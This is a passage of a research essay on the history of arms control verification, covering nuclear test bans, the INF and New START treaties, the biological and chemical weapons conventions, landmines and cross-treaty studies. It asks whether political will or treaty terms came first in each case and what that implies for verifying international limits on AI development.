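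The order mattered because only the United States had the bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept international control while the Americans still had their weapons. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their monopoly before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that researchers also blame secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics for the failure of Baruch's plan.

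In 1946, political will and the proposed treaty terms both fell short. A lack of will was probably the larger problem, since the American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the main risk first. But this reading is uncertain, because we can't tell from the record whether they would have accepted a plan in which both made concessions at every stage.

### Offers that governments expected to fail

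On 10 May 1955 Moscow moved towards the American position by proposing international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage of disarmament. The American delegate welcomed the change, saying that Moscow had "reversed its line". According to SIPRI, the United States nevertheless broke off the talks soon afterwards, although the Soviet delegation wanted to continue. Washington later withdrew its earlier proposals. It looks as if the US government was using inspections as an excuse, or at least had not decided what it wanted.

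That July, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could photograph the other's territory. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and the flights would have helped warn them of one. But the US air force lacked good information about Soviet targets, so the same photographs would have made an American attack more likely to succeed. Moscow refused, and the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe gave it good reason to.

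Governments also made offers so that the other side would take the blame for refusing. SIPRI notes that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspections if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, thought Nixon must have known that the demand had little chance. Soviet calls for general and complete disarmament were just as unlikely to be accepted. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of its official history of the Kennedy years, Kennedy considered supporting a British proposal in 1962 for a test ban with fewer inspections than the Americans wanted, because he was fairly sure that Moscow would reject it and take the blame.

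The number of inspection proposals a country made is little evidence of its sincerity. In one compilation that SIPRI cites, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included intrusive inspections, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. But Americans were not always eager to host inspectors. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

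Nancy Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) gives two reasons why talks on verification fail. Each superpower designed checks to catch an adversary, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy, and opponents of arms control make these real difficulties worse in order to block it. An objection can therefore be technically correct and still serve as a pretext. The clearest evidence of this comes at the end of the study, when the Reagan administration announced that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily.

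### What the scientists disagreed about

A ban on nuclear tests looked like a manageable first step after the failures of 1946 to 1957. In 1958, Eisenhower insisted that scientists agree on how to monitor a ban before diplomats discussed one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought experts could not solve a political problem but eventually agreed to the talks. In an oral history (ADST, 2016), an American participant doubted that Moscow really wanted a ban in 1957 and recalled that Washington would not accept any plan without on-site inspection.

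According to *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998), scientists from eight countries held 30 sessions in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They had the most trouble with underground tests, because the tremor from a small explosion can resemble an earthquake and they had measurements from only one underground explosion. They still concluded that a workable and effective control system was technically feasible, and diplomats began negotiating on 31 October.

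The United States had meanwhile conducted seven more underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic data. American seismologists concluded that small tests would be much harder to detect than the experts had thought. At another meeting in late 1959, the two sides proposed different formulas for the seismic magnitude, M, of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

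Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The Americans expected a 1-kiloton explosion to have a magnitude of 3.65, while the Soviet scientists expected 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, the lower American figure led to an estimate that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be larger than a 1-kiloton test. The Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000, and the 1958 experts had estimated 10,000. A monitoring system would have to pick out a secret test from about eight times as many natural tremors under the American formula as under the Soviet one.

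The Americans also presented a new theory that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the tremor by a factor of up to 300. If the theory was right, monitors could miss an explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity might even make the tremor stronger.

Barth thinks the technical obstacle was real. The American scientists were genuinely worried about detection, and the official records contain no instruction for them to disagree with their Soviet colleagues. The best evidence is that Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of arms control, defended the cavity theory alongside Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban. Bethe had no obvious political reason to make a ban harder to reach. But every scientist's position matched their nationality, and Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists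 were insincere either.

The Defense Department then increased its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. This spending is evidence that good verification was scarce, though better seismology would also have helped the United States track Soviet weapons.

Governments could not use science to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission at one point considered any instrument operated by Soviet technicians unreliable, a standard few test bans could have met.

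### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators planned to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors each year. The American demand started at 20 visits and the Soviet offer at three. In May 1961, the Kennedy administration proposed a sliding scale based on n, the number of tremors in the Soviet Union of magnitude 4.75 or above:

inspections = 12 + (n − 60)/5

The result could not go below 12 or above 20. A year with 80 such tremors would have meant 16 inspections.

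By then the number of inspections was not the main problem. Disputes over the body that would run the system had narrowed by mid-1960, and Jacobson and Stein conclude that the two sides could probably have settled them. But in March 1961 the Soviet Union demanded that three administrators, one from each bloc and one from the neutral countries, replace the body's single head. It later said that the West could have the controls it wanted only as part of general disarmament. On 30 August, the day the United States offered further compromises, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Jacobson and Stein think its preparations must have been well under way by March.

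CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the collapse of the moratorium that the two countries had kept since 1958 to doubts about verification, competition for world opinion, and pressure to resume testing. That pressure existed in the United States as well as the Soviet Union. In February 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Kennedy to resume tests if 60 days of negotiations failed, and by July more than twice as many Americans supported resuming tests as opposed it.

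The table combines figures from the State Department, SIPRI, Jacobson and Stein, and a chronology in Time.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| May and June 1961 | 12 to 20 | No more than 3 |
| November 1961 | No new figure | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7, with an undisclosed fallback of 6 | 2 or 3 |
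| July 1963 | Still sought a comprehensive ban if possible | None |

A misunderstanding made the last stage of the negotiations worse. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 to accept what he thought was an American offer of two to four inspections. He based this on two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean said he had suggested eight to ten inspections, only two of which had to be in areas with few earthquakes, and his aide confirmed this. Soviet negotiators kept referring to two to four.

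A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections a year could matter. Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 suspicious tremors in a year, ten of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test, seven would have a 53 percent chance, and 20 would have a 90 percent chance. With only one secret test, the chance would be 3 percent for three inspections and 7 percent for seven. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also visit the site of a test and find no evidence of it.

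The gap was therefore large enough to matter to a worried government, but even seven inspections were far from foolproof. SIPRI reports that a growing number of American experts thought three would deter cheating. The Soviet Union also offered to allow automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on its territory. Kennedy replied that two or three would be far too few, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought scientists knew too little about Soviet earthquakes for such stations to replace inspectors.

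When the final talks began on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would permit no inspections at all. This could mean that inspections had been an excuse, or that he believed Washington had gone back on its own offer. The evidence does not settle which, and both governments probably had some officials whose worries were sincere and others who hoped the talks would fail.

### The 1963 treaty

The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, and they finished in 12 days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Countries could monitor these without visiting each other's territory. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow.

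Britain and the United States had drafted most of the treaty's text in August 1962, but the Soviet Union had not accepted it then. In 1963 the Soviet negotiators objected to only two clauses. The Americans dropped the clause allowing peaceful explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted the one allowing withdrawal.

Because nearly the same terms failed in 1962 and succeeded in 1963, political will very likely changed first. The most likely cause is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which came close to nuclear war. Finke cites Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war had been at least one in three. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote at the end of the crisis that they wanted progress on arms control. But other things had changed too. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, notes that the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962 and that the public was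 worried about fallout. Governments that had just completed so many tests may also have found it easier to stop.

The terms mattered, since a treaty that required inspections would have failed again in July 1963. But avoiding inspections meant leaving underground tests legal, so the treaty restricted much less. The Joint Chiefs had no major problems with it, and American officials were preparing larger underground tests even before the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Other countries could also still develop nuclear weapons by testing underground, according to the Hoover Institution.

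### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

In the 1970s, Washington and Moscow negotiated two treaties that limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify them at first, although both countries observed the limit. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two governments renegotiated the verification terms between 1982 and 1990. The talks produced better procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, but also showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. The US Senate approved both treaties in 1990.

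Scher and Thiergart argue that effective verification "could be a catalyst for international agreements", and the renegotiated treaties give this claim some support. But these treaties required little change, because both countries were already keeping to the limits.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was much harder to verify because it bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Its designers planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories to detect tremors, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive material, and most of these now operate. Once the treaty is in force, a party can also request an on-site inspection, which needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Negotiators had therefore agreed on terms for verifying a ban on underground tests, which the 1963 treaty had left out.

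The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48; approval required a two-thirds majority. Lubell, who handled public affairs for the American Physical Society, blamed partisanship. For more than two years, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, Jesse Helms, had refused to hold hearings, and the White House had made little effort to win over Republicans who might have supported the treaty.

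Opponents also had substantive objections. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 1999), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that overly ambitious arms control often has bad consequences. Other critics thought that Russia or China could hide very small tests, and that the United States might need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. Detecting the smallest explosions was a real problem that better monitoring could reduce, but no monitoring system could satisfy a senator who wanted the United States to keep the option of testing.

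In this case the treaty's terms changed first, but American political will did not follow. That reading is quite secure for the Senate vote, though a treaty that permitted very small tests might have won more support. Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, a later book on test bans up to the Clinton years, argues that common American assumptions about verification have made stable agreement harder. Supporters must build coalitions within and between countries, and a set of checks that satisfies one group may lose the support of another.

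The entry-into-force clause has made the problem worse. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, and at the end of 2025 nine of those ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia, the ninth, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The argument about detecting nuclear tests also continues. *Proceedings December 2025* (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, cites the CIA director and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in support of President Trump's claim that Russia and China had tested in secret. But only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon from 1999 through 2025, so other countries' restraint did not depend on the test ban treaty being in force.

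### When Moscow accepted inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors checked the initial missile counts, watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that the bases had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, starting at 20 a year. In 1961 Khrushchev had told Kennedy that more than three test-ban inspections a year would be espionage. The comparison is not exact, because test-ban inspectors might have gone anywhere with an unexplained tremor. But the INF Treaty also let American inspectors live beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, in Russia, and monitor what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna,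 Utah.

President Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles worldwide in 1981, and the Soviet Union had refused. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted better relations and lower military spending, and he eventually accepted both their elimination and intrusive inspections. The United States then reduced its demands for access to suspicious sites, partly because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive places, as Colby had predicted.

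Political will in Moscow changed first, since the INF Treaty's central term was already six years old when the treaty was signed. Two years earlier, SIPRI had argued that changes in the wider political relationship were much more likely to affect attitudes to verification than verification was to affect the relationship, and the treaty fits that prediction well. It is less certain why Moscow changed. The United States had begun to place new missiles in Europe in 1983, which gave Moscow more to gain from a ban. If that was decisive, American pressure had enlarged the Soviet win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval in Moscow. Good inspections still mattered because they helped win the Senate's approval.

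Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and accused the United States of its own violations. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, and its officials also complained that the treaty did not limit China. The United States said it had detected the violation but could not persuade Russia to correct it. Weak enforcement and declining political will contributed more to the treaty's end than poor detection did.

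### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries suspended inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

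New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises Trump for making no attempt to negotiate a successor. Trump also rejected President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

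In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026), but Russia itself had suspended its participation in New START three years earlier. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons as a group of three for the first time, in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association points out that the five main nuclear powers have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and that no negotiations on limits were under way by December.

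The United States and Russia had already used these limits and inspections for years, so political will clearly failed before the terms did. This is one of the best-supported conclusions in the history of nuclear arms control, but it applies only to a treaty between those two countries. Nobody has yet found terms for a treaty with China, which has far fewer warheads than either and would not want to make that difference permanent.

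### How far the comparison with AI goes

In these cases, political will usually came first, and the terms then limited how much governments could agree on. Hatz's review gives several reasons to be careful about expecting the same with AI. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are one kind of military technology and were controlled by governments from the start, AI has uses throughout the economy, and private companies lead its development. AI also changes faster, and there is no common view of its dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

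Verifying an AI agreement also differs from verifying a nuclear one. Other countries can detect an underground nuclear test from its tremors, but a training run produces no similar signal. Chips are easier to control than software, but hidden chips would be harder for inspectors to detect than hidden uranium because they are not radioactive. And once someone publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, which has no close nuclear equivalent. Some researchers in the review are still optimistic that, by concentrating on chips and preparing early, governments could reduce the problem to one they have handled before.

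Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite these differences. A failed nuclear policy can serve as a warning against a similar AI policy, and a successful one can be instructive even if it would not work for AI. For example, according to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which fits Salib's argument that China will not accept permanent second place in AI. According to the same study, the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other, and no similar agreement on AI should be expected until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would look like.

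The review may make the comparison look more useful than it is, because it covers only works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz also notes that nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. We can't test, for example, whether a treaty would have been signed in 1963 without the missile crisis.

Long negotiations could also be a bigger problem for AI than they were for nuclear testing. The physics of a nuclear explosion stayed the same during the five years between the first expert talks and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. AI training methods keep improving, so negotiators might agree on how to detect a dangerous training run and then find that a much smaller one had become just as dangerous.

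An AI version of the 1963 compromise would limit only what other countries can see from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. Governments would avoid a fight over inspectors, but developers could keep improving their models in existing data centres, much as the superpowers kept testing underground.

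## Whether stronger treaty texts work better: biological and chemical weapons, and studies of many treaties

The nuclear cases are mostly about whether governments would agree to a treaty. The bans on biological and chemical weapons show more about what happens after governments sign. Nearly every country has joined both, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. The chemical ban has worked better, as we would expect if strong terms matter after signing, although its text is probably only part of the reason.

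### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They do not have to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

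The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons seemed a sufficient deterrent. The Soviet Union expanded its programme at about the time it signed. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

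Inspectors might have discovered some of this much earlier. But in 1972 Moscow was still refusing on-site inspections of its weapons programmes, so it would probably have stayed out of a convention that required them. A stronger text would then have reduced membership without closing any Soviet laboratories, although other governments would have known that Moscow had promised nothing.

From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and business secrets at risk. American drug companies had similar worries.

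These objections had some basis. A laboratory can grow a dangerous amount of a pathogen from a tiny sample, using the same equipment that makes vaccines, so inspectors would need to look very closely to find anything. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections thorough enough to be convincing reveal too much. But the United States proposed no better system of inspections, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. A government that wanted verification and disliked only the draft would have had a reason to keep the group going, so American political will was probably lacking too.

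The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system. Even small changes look hard to agree on. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that to make companies selling made-to-order DNA screen for dangerous sequences, governments would only need to clarify that existing agreements, including the convention, already require it. But the paper says consensus is likely to be difficult in the current political climate.

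### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both while inspectors watch. Chemical companies report on certain substances and accept routine inspections. Any member can also request a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, although none has done so. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the system from The Hague, has about 500 staff, while the biological convention has a support unit of three or four people.

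Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States had about 27,800 tonnes and finished on 7 July 2023. Both missed their final deadline of 2012, but OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the entire declared stockpile.

Some of this destruction would have happened without the convention. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The 1990 agreement never took effect. If the two countries had carried it out anyway, they would have destroyed about 57,800 of their 67,800 tonnes, so the convention would account for only the last 10,000, or about 15 percent. This probably understates the convention's effect, because Russia struggled to pay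 for destruction in the 1990s, and other governments might have helped less if destruction had not been a treaty obligation.

Declared stockpiles include only the weapons a government admits to having. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

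Syria is the convention's clearest failure. It joined in 2013 because the United States had threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed and destroyed them. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons, including in a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Russia had already used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this had little effect on a government fighting for survival.

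The inspectors in Syria had noticed gaps in its declaration for years, so detection worked better than enforcement. But states usually join treaties they already mean to obey, and Syria is a rare example of one that joined under threat. Even this unwilling government gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of air strikes probably did more to achieve this than the treaty's text, but the convention supplied the inspectors and a procedure for destroying the chemicals.

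### What else differed between the two bans

The ban on biological weapons seemed to need less verification in 1972 because the United States had decided that the weapons had little military value. But both superpowers had huge stockpiles of chemical weapons and planned for their use in a European war. Neither would have given them up without checking on the other.

Compliance was also easier to check for chemical weapons than for biological ones. An army needs many tonnes of nerve agent, which requires factories and storage sites, while a biological weapons programme can be hidden in a few rooms. AI has features of both. The largest training runs need sites at least as conspicuous as a chemical plant, but a model's weights, like bacteria, are easy to reproduce.

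The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies hosted trial inspections and helped negotiators find ways to protect trade secrets. They also had a commercial reason to want ratification, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The industry estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. In Putnam's terms, the trade rules enlarged the American win-set. The draft biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable reason to accept inspectors.

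The end of the Cold War helped as well. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive chemical inspections in 1987, the same year it accepted them for missiles. However, the biological protocol failed a decade after the Cold War ended, so better relations between the superpowers cannot have been enough.

The chemical convention has the stronger text partly because inspections were practical and industry wanted a treaty. Those conditions also made governments more likely to comply. With only two treaties to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference in results comes from the text.

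### Landmines

Landmines allow a different comparison, between governments' responses to the same treaty text. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and relies mostly on members' own reports to check compliance. More than 160 countries have joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

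In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. All five border Russia, which had used mines heavily since invading Ukraine in 2022, and their governments wanted the option of mining their own borders. They left because they judged that forgoing mines had become a greater risk to their security, not because other members had cheated or the rules had changed.

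Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, so they may have valued the treaty less than its founders did. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, which shows that having a dangerous neighbour does not by itself determine whether a state leaves.

The text still affected how countries could leave. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but a member at war must wait until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for, and several other members objected. The negotiators could also have made the ban depend on Russia joining. Poland and the Baltic states would then have had less reason to leave, but they might never have given up mines.

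A government that joined a limit on AI training while a rival stayed out would face the same problem as Finland as soon as relations with that rival worsened, even if inspectors monitored the members well.

### Results from many treaties

Individual cases differ in several ways at once, so some researchers look for patterns across many treaties. The largest effort is a review that Steven Hoffman led over ten years and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. His team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty among three or more countries. Of these, 82 were good and detailed enough to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

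The team converted each study's result to a common scale to compare outcomes such as child labour rates and trade flows. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of what the treaties intended. For example, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments could win diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

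The review also compared four kinds of terms in treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement clauses.

This seems to support the view that treaty terms matter and to weaken the case for putting verification first. But much of what counts as oversight or transparency in these fields is governments reporting on themselves, which tells us little about how well inspectors who count chips or missiles would work. An average across many weak inspection systems could also hide the effect of a few strong ones.

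The finding on enforcement has a further problem, because states choose which treaties include enforcement clauses. Governments that are serious about a goal may be more willing to accept penalties, in which case political will would explain both the clause and the good results. But if states add penalties mainly to treaties they expect others to break, the comparison understates how much the penalties help.

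Effects were also largest soon after countries signed. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman writes that studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of entry into force found none. He and Poirier think this is because negotiations change attitudes, as officials from many countries meet, campaigners get involved, and newspapers cover the talks. Chayes and Chayes would agree. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties when they were already changing their policies.

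### Treaties that attract willing states

This possibility is the selection effect, a distortion that arises because states join the treaties they already meant to obey. In its simplest form:

observed gap = effect of the treaty + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose willing governments would follow a rule 90 percent of the time and unwilling ones 30 percent of the time, with or without a treaty. If only the willing governments sign, members will comply 60 percentage points more often than non-members, even though the treaty has not changed any government's behavior.

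The best-known dispute about this concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept Article VIII of its rules promise not to restrict everyday payments abroad, such as those for imports. The IMF does not directly reward countries that accept or punish those that do not, and a country cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar countries that had not. Simmons argued that breaking a legal promise harms a government's reputation more than changing an ordinary policy does.

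Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, covering up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, and compared the problem to a badly run drug trial. If patients choose whether to take the drug, researchers cannot tell whether a difference in health comes from the drug or from existing differences between the patients who chose it and those who did not. Drug trials avoid this problem by assigning patients at random, which researchers cannot do with countries and treaties.

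In the IMF data, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in the four years or so before they accepted Article VIII. The IMF encourages countries to accept once they have removed most of their restrictions. Much of the compliance therefore came before the commitment, which casts doubt on whether the commitment caused it.

Researchers can adjust for measurable factors such as economic growth or foreign reserves, but von Stein worried about unmeasured ones, and gives political will as an example from earlier research. The method she used estimates which countries will accept Article VIII and which will restrict payments, then compares the errors in the two estimates. If countries that accept more readily than expected also restrict less than expected, something unmeasured probably explains both. For countries that had accepted, the correlation between these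 errors was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. Once von Stein adjusted for this, acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country removed them, and by almost nothing after that.

In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that treaties attract willing states but deny that this makes treaties useless. A government that sincerely intends to comply may later face a crisis in which cheating is tempting, and it may try harder to avoid cheating because it has promised. They add that a government may improve its behaviour before it signs, to be sure that it can comply, and that this improvement is also an effect of the treaty.

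Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable in von Stein's model almost perfectly predicted which countries had accepted, and the method cannot produce a reliable estimate under those conditions. When they ran the model with and without the correction for unmeasured factors, the correction lowered the first-year effect only from 13.7 points to 9.8. Most of the drop from 27 points came from other choices, such as how to account for time since the last restriction.

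Simmons and Hopkins then tried to measure political will. They assumed that a government committed to an open economy would show it in other ways, so they looked at whether it let capital move freely, whether it belonged to the world trade system and how democratic it was. They paired countries that accepted Article VIII with countries that did not accept it but had behaved similarly over the previous four years. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 that accepted it.

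The estimates from this dispute vary widely. The first row comes from von Stein's counts of countries with and without restrictions.

| Comparison | What it allows for | Reduction in restrictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All countries that accepted and all that did not | Nothing | 50 |
| Simmons | Measured conditions | Up to 27 |
| von Stein | Measured and unmeasured conditions | 13 in the first year, then almost none |
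| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched countries, including signs of political will | 18 in the year of acceptance, 24 a year later |

About half of the 50-point gap disappears even on the estimates most favourable to the treaty. The rest is less certain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the 24-point estimate runs from 4 to 43, which easily includes von Stein's 13. Matching also cannot rule out the influence of some form of political will that the three signs miss. It seems that the promise had some effect of its own, at least at first, and that simple comparisons greatly exaggerate it.

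The dispute does not show whether strong terms work better than weak ones, because every country accepted the same text. But some IMF members without restrictions had already decided to change, so counting them can overstate the treaty's effect. Counting weapons destroyed under the chemical convention can overstate its effect for the same reason.

### When states write in monitoring and punishment

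Barbara Koremenos studies an earlier question, why treaties get the terms they do. *What's left out and why?* (Koremenos 2013) uses a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. About a third have a formal punishment clause, including 46 percent of economic agreements and 44 percent of human rights agreements, but only 17 percent of security agreements and 9 percent of environmental agreements.

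Researchers recorded the problems states faced in each case separately from the terms they chose. A strong temptation to cheat raised the probability of a punishment clause by about 29 percentage points on average. Doubt about whether a government would still want to keep its promise later, for instance after a change of leadership, raised it by 43 points. For a security agreement among several countries, Koremenos's estimates imply a 14 percent chance of a formal punishment clause if neither problem is present and a 90 percent chance if both are. With only two countries, the chance when both problems are present falls to 61 percent, probably because each country can punish the other directly.

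An AI treaty between the United States and China would have both problems.

Difficulty in observing what other states are doing had no clear effect on punishment, but *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos 2016) finds that it matters more for monitoring. About 60 percent of the sampled agreements provide for monitoring, including 89 percent of disarmament agreements but none of the monetary ones. States seem to want monitoring where cheating would be hard to see, rather than adding it out of habit. This supports the view that verification is a real need and not just an excuse.

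States sometimes leave out a punishment clause that their situation seems to call for. Koremenos found 13 such agreements and suggests that many rely on an unwritten understanding that violators will face consequences. Their members tended to have very different political systems and unequal military power. The sample is tiny, and data on political systems exist for only seven of the 13, but the description fits the United States and China fairly well. The two might agree on limits on AI and leave the penalties unstated.

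A written clause can also have little effect. Koremenos classes the Biological Weapons Convention as having a formal punishment clause because it lets states complain to the Security Council. The convention is also the only agreement in the sample with a formal reward for complying. Yet no state complained to the Council under the convention until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation. Statistical studies that record only whether a clause exists would miss this weakness.

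In *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the opening chapter of a book based on the same sample, Koremenos argues that states often will not ratify an agreement without the right terms, however involved they were in the talks. That would make terms a source of political will. But the book takes governments' preferences as given, and the sample includes only agreements that took effect. It therefore leaves out both treaties that failed because nobody could design acceptable inspections and treaties that no government wanted. A binding limit on frontier AI would currently be missing too, and we cannot tell from the sample which of these reasons would explain its absence.

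## Ozone and climate: terms that changed what states wanted, and terms that did not

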